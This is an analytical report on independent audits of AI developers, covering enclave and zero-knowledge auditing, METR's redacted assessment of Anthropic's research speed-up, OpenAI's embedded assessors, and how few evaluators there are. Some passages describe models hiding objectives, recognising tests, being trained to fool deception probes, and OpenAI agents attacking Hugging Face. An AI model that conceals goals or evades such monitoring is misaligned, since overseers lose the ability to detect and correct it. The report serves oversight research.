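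(0.10 × 0.005) / (0.10 × 0.005 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.06%

If no test can expose the model, the probability stays at 10% however many tests it passes. Real tests are also not independent, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. Behavioural tests can therefore rule out clumsy concealment but not skilful concealment, which becomes more likely as models improve.

The evidence for the "audit gap" is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu code California's SB-53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act as needing the same access (tests of behaviour plus documents), but they mark the gap as closable only for Article 55. The difference comes from their judgement of what each text implies about AI models. They checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording and relied on secondary sources for the others.

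The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that the laws don't demand proof that a model has no hidden objectives. By their own account, SB-53 explicitly requires a transparency report on catastrophic risks and the reporting of critical incidents within 15 days. They infer the requirement to show that a model has no hidden objectives. Regulators in many fields ask companies to follow a careful process because proof of safety is unattainable. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be partly deliberate, but say that the legal texts still claim more than a process can support. The reply rebuts the claim in their title about what governance demands, but it doesn't justify a developer telling the public that a model has no hidden objectives on the basis of behavioural tests alone.

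Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's activations. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% will flag 95 of them and 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false. Reading only the flagged responses would still save an auditor a lot of time, but it would not establish that deception is absent.

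Developers could also train a model to look innocent to a known probe. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose that auditors combine three kinds of evidence about a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons:

- a probe that detects when a prompt calls for this behaviour
- activation patching, which replaces some of the activations to find out which parts of the model cause the behaviour
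- a comparison of the model before and after its safety training

Under the proposal, someone independent would set the pass marks in advance, and the auditor would publish the result even if the evidence failed to reproduce. If the method didn't work, governments would narrow the claims they ask developers to support. The experiment is reasonable, but it requires access to the model's weights, so auditors would run it inside a secure enclave.

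### A test that reveals neither weights nor questions

A secure enclave can run a program on data that even the owner of the computer can't see. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using such hardware to audit AI models without exposing sensitive data or proprietary models.

The method depends on cryptographic fingerprints, which are short strings that a computer calculates from files. Changing a single character of a file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. With a common length of 256 bits, the chance that two given files share a fingerprint is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

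Suppose a developer wants to keep the weights of model M secret, and a tester wants to keep the questions secret. A test could go like this:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of M's weights, and the tester publishes one of the questions and answers. Each adds a long random number to the file first, so that nobody can confirm a guess about its contents. Neither side can now swap its file without others noticing.
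2. Both sides read the program that will run the test, including the harness and the scoring rule. They make sure that it can output only the score.
3. The enclave loads the program. The processor signs a statement that contains the program's fingerprint, using a secret key built into the chip. Both sides check the signature, so they know that the program in the enclave is the one they read.
4. Each side encrypts its file so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it in.
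5. The program calculates the fingerprints of both files again and stops if either differs from the published one. Otherwise it puts the questions to M and scores the answers.
6. The enclave releases a signed record with the score and the fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the program. It then erases the files.

Anyone can check the record with the chip maker's public key. The record shows that the weights with this fingerprint got this score on the questions with that fingerprint, under a known program. Readers don't have to take the developer's or the tester's word for it, and the tester no longer has to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

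### What the signed record leaves open

The record doesn't show which model customers use, so the developer could test M and sell a different model. Ruling this out would require the servers that answer customers to produce signed statements with the same fingerprint of the weights. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues suggest a simpler check, in which auditors develop statistical signatures to compare the audited model with the deployed one. Even if the weights are identical, the product may have different filters, tools and instructions from the tested version.

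A developer could also run 20 versions of a model through the enclave and publish only the best record, which would still have a genuine signature. To prevent this, someone would have to keep a public count of all the runs.

A signature doesn't make a test valid, either. An enclave would sign a benchmark score even if the answer key were faulty. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that strong evidence in a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

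The record may also cover less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that fingerprinted web pages at 3,413 public addresses. It excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. The fingerprints were correct only for the part the software had read. Similarly, an enclave could sign a score from a harness that cut every answer off halfway. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that each record state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out.

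Finally, everyone has to trust the hardware. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges this dependence on the chip makers and cites BadRAM, a practical attack on enclaves that tampers with how a computer addresses its memory. Such attacks are a particular concern if the developer owns the machine, so it would be safer to run the test on a computer that neither side controls.

### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. To use one for an AI model, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights and breaks the model's computation into additions and multiplications. The developer then runs the model and produces a proof that every step was correct for those weights. Others can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

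In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combined short, quickly checked proofs about a model's individual outputs into one certificate of its performance on a dataset. They demonstrated this on a sample of real-world models. The drawback is that making the proofs takes a lot of computation. A language model with 70 billion weights does about 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A 500-token answer takes about 70 trillion, and the proof has to account for all of them. A typical image classifier needs only a few billion for a picture.

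| | Zero-knowledge proofs | Secure enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| What readers must trust | The mathematics, and the software that implements it | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to attack |
| What stays secret | The weights; in South and colleagues' method the questions are public | Both the weights and the questions |
| Size of model | Image classifiers at the scale of ImageNet, a large photo collection, in 2024 | 7 to 70 billion weights, as estimated in May 2026 |
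| Main cost | Making the proof, which grows with every step the model takes | Special hardware, and overhead that becomes prohibitive for the largest models |

The figure for image classifiers comes from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which presented the first such proof at that scale and left language models to future work. The estimate for enclaves comes from Seth and Sankarapu and applies to probes and small-scale activation patching. They consider full activation patching not yet feasible on frontier models with 405 billion or more weights.

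For language models, then, enclaves are the more practical choice for now. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tested its PySyft system with Anthropic and UK AISI, using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. The test protected both the model and the evaluation, but all parties had to be online at the same time, and Brundage and colleagues report that it covered only small systems that were not in production. Charnock and colleagues say that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs both need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

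### The risks of letting auditors in

Enclaves can protect a test, but they are little help when an auditor needs to read board minutes or interview staff. Developers can use older methods for that, such as supervised reading rooms, company laptops and accounts that expire. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format, but not yet feasible.

Hurel and colleagues studied what could go wrong for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank on defence and security. They identify seven risks:

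| Risk | How an auditor's access could lead to it | A control they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Keep the weights in an enclave that allows no export |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Approve access to information only where the auditor needs it |
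| Model manipulation | Someone plants a backdoor or removes safety training | None listed separately |
| Safety bypass | Someone learns how to get past the safeguards | Limit the time for attacks, and agree how to disclose flaws |
| Accidental exposure | Someone stores a sensitive file in the wrong place | Security training, and software that detects leaks |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an auditor's login | Hardware security keys |
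| Access persistence | An account stays open after the audit | Logins that expire automatically |

They then rate seven types of access against these risks. Changing a model's weights is the most dangerous, while sending prompts and reading evaluation results are among the least. Every type carries some risk, since even someone who can only send prompts could use the answers to train an imitation. Strangely, their list of controls has no entry for manipulation, the risk most closely tied to changing the weights. The nearest control, listed under safety bypass, is to keep any retraining of the model in an isolated environment.

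Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and base them mainly on published research and the judgement of 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Google supported the study and has an interest in how much access outsiders get. But Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and for protections that match the risk of each evaluation.

There is little evidence that auditors have caused such harm, and many of the study's examples don't involve evaluators. In the closest example, from 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a file-sharing network. This is a good reason not to send out copies of the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse supervised access to weights that never leave the developer.

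Some of the controls could also undermine the audit. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review the pattern of an evaluator's queries, which would help them spot someone copying the model but would also show them what the auditor is testing. Brundage and colleagues instead want a test environment in which the developer can't observe or influence the tests, so that it can't prepare for them next time. As a compromise, an independent party could keep the logs and open them to the developer only when there are signs of a breach.

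## What can the public check when an auditor's evidence is redacted?

An auditor with deep access to a company may still publish very little of what it saw. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI now helps with the research. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could not see most of the reasons for the conclusion.

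METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* starts from the concern that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly speeds up AI research. The amount of speedup also affects Anthropic's own commitments, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

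### What METR saw

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The data included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- figures on training compute, staff numbers and the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms
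- the amount of code that staff produced, and spending on AI agents
- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews covered a wide but predefined range of topics and left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic declined to provide relevant information. It also redacted METR's detailed description of the data, so the public has only a summary.

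Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believed nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably improved METR's work, but it also means the company under assessment prepared part of the evidence.

### How METR reached its estimate

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

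acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year before)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that Anthropic had made nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. METR was less certain overall than this interval suggests, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The extra caution is partly because the estimate depends on choices the interval doesn't cover. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

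Suppose the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 1.9 times. If the earlier scores missed some real progress and the true earlier rate was 13.5 points a year, the acceleration falls to about 1.4 times, even though Anthropic's current rate of improvement is unchanged.

The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade. METR also said its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index had sometimes understated new models' real-world effects.

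### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Applied to the estimate of 1.9, this gives AI a contribution of

0.80 × (1.9 − 1) = 0.72

Without it, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its earlier rate. The calculation is only a rough guide, because AI and the other causes may strengthen each other.

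Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

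The two figures can both be right. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster, and the other half consists of experiments that take as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85

METR saw no evidence of a shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, so METR was not confident about this. The assessors also disagreed with each other, and the headline estimate is what most of them believed.

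### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under a twofold acceleration. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

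A reader who sees that the acceleration is "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine a factor of 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. Outsiders could not have learned this from the public version alone, which is a good reason to have an auditor read the private one.

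Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and its card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, and their high scores at the end of the series make the recent trend steeper. Three of these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

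Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain, but outsiders can't test them.

Some of these figures also measure different things. The August report's figure measures how much AI speeds up research, while METR's 1.9 measures how much faster benchmark scores are rising, whatever the cause. If Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old rate without AI, then AI multiplies its progress by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. A company could therefore truthfully report that its scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI was speeding up its research by a factor well below two.

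METR used the same company's index and scores as the Haiku card, so its figure does not replicate the card's, and if those scores are wrong, both figures are wrong.

### The rules on redaction

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

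METR exercised this right. Its public report has a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR says the table or the rest of the report covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. The public can't examine that evidence, compare it with other sources or reach its own conclusions. METR says that people therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

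This is a step back from METR's assessment, earlier in the year, of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the redaction statement in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted otherwise. Readers of that report could see most of what had persuaded METR.

An auditor can still do useful work with evidence that it can't publish. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its sample size and for the wording and framing of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material behind this judgement, which included the survey's questions and some results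 of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The public usually has much less information. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that there was virtually no public information about the survey behind the fourfold figure.

### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk that METR is worried about.

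The second reason is convincing for methods, such as a new training technique, but much less so for facts, such as how many people answered a survey. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is methods and how much is facts.

Anthropic couldn't use its redactions to change METR's overall conclusion, and it let METR publish the criticism of its August report. This is some evidence that it was not simply hiding bad news. It is less clear which conclusion would have suited Anthropic. Its chief executive was calling for slower progress, which made the finding awkward, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up.

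Several steps could reduce the public's reliance on METR without publishing the secrets. A second evaluator could read the full report and state whether it reached the same conclusion. METR could publish each assessor's own estimate, which would show how far they disagreed without revealing any of Anthropic's data. Anthropic could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the unredacted report now and release the text once its secrets were out of date, so that readers could check that the text hadn't changed. Mowshowitz supports the more forceful option of having Congress subpoena Anthropic.

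McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis would help outsiders check METR's conclusions only if it contained evidence that Anthropic had kept out of METR's report.

### What an outsider can still do

The redactions affect METR's findings unequally:

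| METR's finding | What an outsider can do | What an outsider can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | Test the released models and fit the trend again | Test Models 2, 3 and 4 |
| Training compute is not the cause | Compare this with outside estimates of Anthropic's computing capacity | Read the records of how much each training run used |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Check whether the reasoning makes sense | Examine most of the evidence behind it |
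| Nothing obvious will stop progress for 12 months | Wait and see | Examine the limits that METR considered |
| The August report understated the acceleration | Compare its wording with METR's figure of 1.97 | Read the private version |

Some of these checks will become easier if Anthropic releases Model 4, because anyone could then run it on public benchmarks. The released version may differ from the one METR had data on, as happened with OpenAI's o3, but a very large difference in scores would raise questions. The 80% estimate is the hardest to check, because even a complete set of scores would show only how fast the models improved. To find out why they improved, an outsider would need to know how the research was done.

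### Newer terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

McCandlish described METR's assessment as separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme, which has different terms. In October 2026, Anthropic set out three tiers of outside access. Six METR researchers are taking part. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and may redact only information in defined categories.

This is better for readers than a right to remove anything non-public, but how much better depends on how broad the categories are. A category that covered everything "commercially sensitive" could have allowed most of the redactions in METR's November report.

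OpenAI's terms have also changed. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether an important paragraph has been removed.

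In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research is studying covert misbehaviour. ITPro reports that METR has two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also reports that Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and that Goodfire analyses models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

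Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Mowshowitz quotes them at length, and they are clearly better than the summer's:

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | What the company may redact | The evaluator's rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pilot, with METR and Redwood | Internal code, documents and some staff | 21 July to 11 August | Sensitive information | Could not independently disclose redactions |
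| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | 12 August to 29 October | Anything non-public | Could disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, with METR | Close to an employee's, for six researchers | From October | Information in defined categories | Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI's first phase, with Apollo | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four months, for a team of six | Confidential information, on request, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

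Apollo will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo has promised to state which questions it could not assess. It will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest.

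### What Apollo may repeat from employees

Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for two weeks in August. Apollo can look for the gap in the logs and report the failure if it finds one. If the logs are missing, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal, but not what the engineer said.

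The rule stops a mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, and an attestation puts the company on record. But the rule works worst when an employee knows about something that left no other trace, which is when an interview is most valuable.

Employees who want to raise a concern, such as one about a manager, may also hesitate to come forward. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has pre-approved certain staff to talk to the assessors. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

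### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that the November programme was much narrower. Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff helps evaluators find their own blind spots.

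Mowshowitz shared this view of the pledge but welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had done this without being forced to. He noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise when it presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. This access includes source code, training data and model checkpoints.

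That access may be more useful than an ordinary employee's for some of Apollo's work. Apollo needs training data to judge whether training rewarded subversion, and many employees probably can't see all of it. But to establish that models have *never* attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo also needs to hear about unlogged incidents, which staff may have discussed only on Slack. Employees can normally read such messages and talk to colleagues without asking the company first, so the first phase does not provide "employee-like access" in any ordinary sense.

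If Apollo's four months began when OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November, they will end in mid-March 2027. OpenAI has also released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), has changed over time. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. The figures come from OpenAI, but outsiders can analyse the trend themselves instead of relying on an assessor's description.

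## Who gets to audit AI developers, and why does it matter that they are few?

Because of redactions, readers have to rely on an auditor's judgement, so they need to know who chose the auditor and whether anyone else examined the same evidence. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen the evaluators who work inside them, from a small field in which some organisations share funders and staff.

### Monopoly and concentration

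It is tempting to call this a monopoly, but the word fits only part of it.

A developer alone decides whether evaluators get access to its unreleased models, weights, records and staff, unless a law or a court forces it to grant access. This control weakens when a model goes on sale, because anyone with an account can then test it within the terms of service.

"Concentration" describes the evaluators' position more accurately than "monopoly". A few evaluators have nearly all the deep access, but none can stop a developer from admitting another. An evaluator can still have a monopoly over a single finding. For example, no evaluator other than METR has published a judgement on the evidence Anthropic showed METR about the pace of Anthropic's research.

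A law could give one state body a monopoly on judging AI developers. The closest example is the European Commission, which alone can enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, though others may still test the models. The United States has no equivalent, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works through voluntary agreements.

### What a developer controls

In 2025, OpenAI described outside testing as "inviting external experts" to test its models. The company decides whom to invite and what they may examine.

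Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment in which OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so readers will at least know how its access was limited. Transluce can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

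A developer can also limit what auditors examine. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI, but the first assessment covers only one training run, within which METR sets its own priorities. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Auditors' time can also be limited. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, two researchers from METR and one from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the researchers first got two days on site, and that two more invitations brought the total to six days.

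Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio is on that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is over. That prospect could give SecureBio a reason to be less critical of Anthropic, though it may not affect SecureBio at all.

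The companies may have chosen their evaluators well, and Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's four assessors good picks. But outsiders can't compare the chosen evaluators' findings with what an evaluator less welcome to the companies would have found.

### How small the field is

The organisations that did most of the publicly known work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 fit in a short table:

| Evaluator | Work with developers | Type and funding |
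|---|---|---|
| METR | Six staff inside Anthropic, assessments at OpenAI, and a risk report that also covered Google and Meta | Non-profit; takes no money from AI companies |
| Apollo Research | Six staff at OpenAI for four months, and a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose |
| Transluce | Six weeks inside OpenAI from early December | Non-profit; takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs |
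| Goodfire | Analysis of OpenAI's models during training | Company; Anthropic invested in it in 2025 |
| SecureBio | Tests of OpenAI's models before release, and reviews for Anthropic | Non-profit |
| Redwood Research | OpenAI's summer pilot, with METR | Non-profit |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Model tests and attacks on safeguards at Anthropic | Company; Anthropic pays for the work |
| UK AISI | Tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Government |

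METR is the only assessor with embedded work at both companies. The list of assessors also changes slowly. In a filing on OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and the US and UK institutes as its outside testers, and gave its older o1 model as an example. METR and Apollo are now two of OpenAI's four embedded assessors.

Some evaluators have also done research with developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the pilot builds on earlier joint research with OpenAI, including a study of training meant to stop models from scheming against their developers. That experience should help Apollo's team find problems, but it may also make them slower to doubt methods that Apollo helped to test.

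METR gets its money from individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies, including UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Readers who see METR and UK AISI agree about a model may want to know about this funding.

Having few evaluators can also limit what each one gets to see. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from METR's embedded staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks, because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR tries to limit this risk by separating the embedded team from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. If each developer had its own qualified evaluator, developers would fear leaks less.

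### Shared funders and staff

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman maps the links between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has given a lot to AI safety.

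His examples include Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, who runs an organisation called Guidelight. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy.

Bak-Coleman says that the map is not exhaustive and that he relied heavily on AI to help make it. The map shows connections but does not establish influence. He argues that the connections still matter because the public has to believe that evaluators are independent. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that assessed those companies.

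The direction of any bias is also hard to predict. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report about the company, while one who gives because they fear AI might destroy humanity might find an alarming report more useful. Neither needs to ask for a particular finding, because evaluators can guess what their donors care about.

### When three auditors are little better than one

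Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each auditor misses it 30% of the time. If three auditors work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.3³ = 2.7%

Now suppose that a shared cause blinds all three at once in 20% of cases. Each auditor still misses 30% of faults overall, so each must miss 12.5% in the remaining cases:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30

The chance that all three miss the fault becomes

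0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³ = 20.2%

More auditors barely help:

| Auditors | All miss the fault, if independent | All miss it, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

A weaker auditor with different blind spots would be much more useful. Suppose one of the three makes way for an outsider who misses 40% of faults, but whose misses have nothing to do with the others'. The chance that everyone misses the fault falls to

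0.40 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125²) = 8.5%

A developer that always picks the most experienced of the same few evaluators could therefore end up with a worse set of audits than one that tries a less experienced group. These rates are assumed, but the result holds whenever the shared cause accounts for most of the misses.

Several things could blind evaluators in this way:

- **Funders.** Evaluators who depend on the same donors may all neglect a risk that those donors consider minor.
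- **Test suites.** If everyone runs the same tests, everyone has the same gaps, and a model that recognises the tests can fool them all.
- **Future access.** An evaluator who hopes for an invitation to the next project has a reason to be tactful about this one. So do its competitors.
- **AI judges.** If evaluators use the same model to read transcripts, its mistakes become everyone's mistakes.
- **The developer's own data.** An error in a company's records will mislead every evaluator who starts from them.

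The Hugging Face investigation shows why AI judges are hard to avoid. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, although they acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A second team using the same model to analyse the same logs might well have made the same mistakes.

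The calculation also assumes the auditors look for the same fault. OpenAI's four assessors mostly have different jobs, although Apollo and METR both look for misbehaviour connected with training. For most other claims, OpenAI has at most one outside auditor, so the relevant figure is closer to 30% than to 2.7%.

### Anthropic pays a business partner

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find flaws and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, enough for 200 AAL-2 audits at the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give.

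Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic cited the work's urgency as its reason and said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that neither kind of funding exists yet.

Payment is only part of the conflict of interest, because Accenture also sells Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its models. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* reports that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use the tool.

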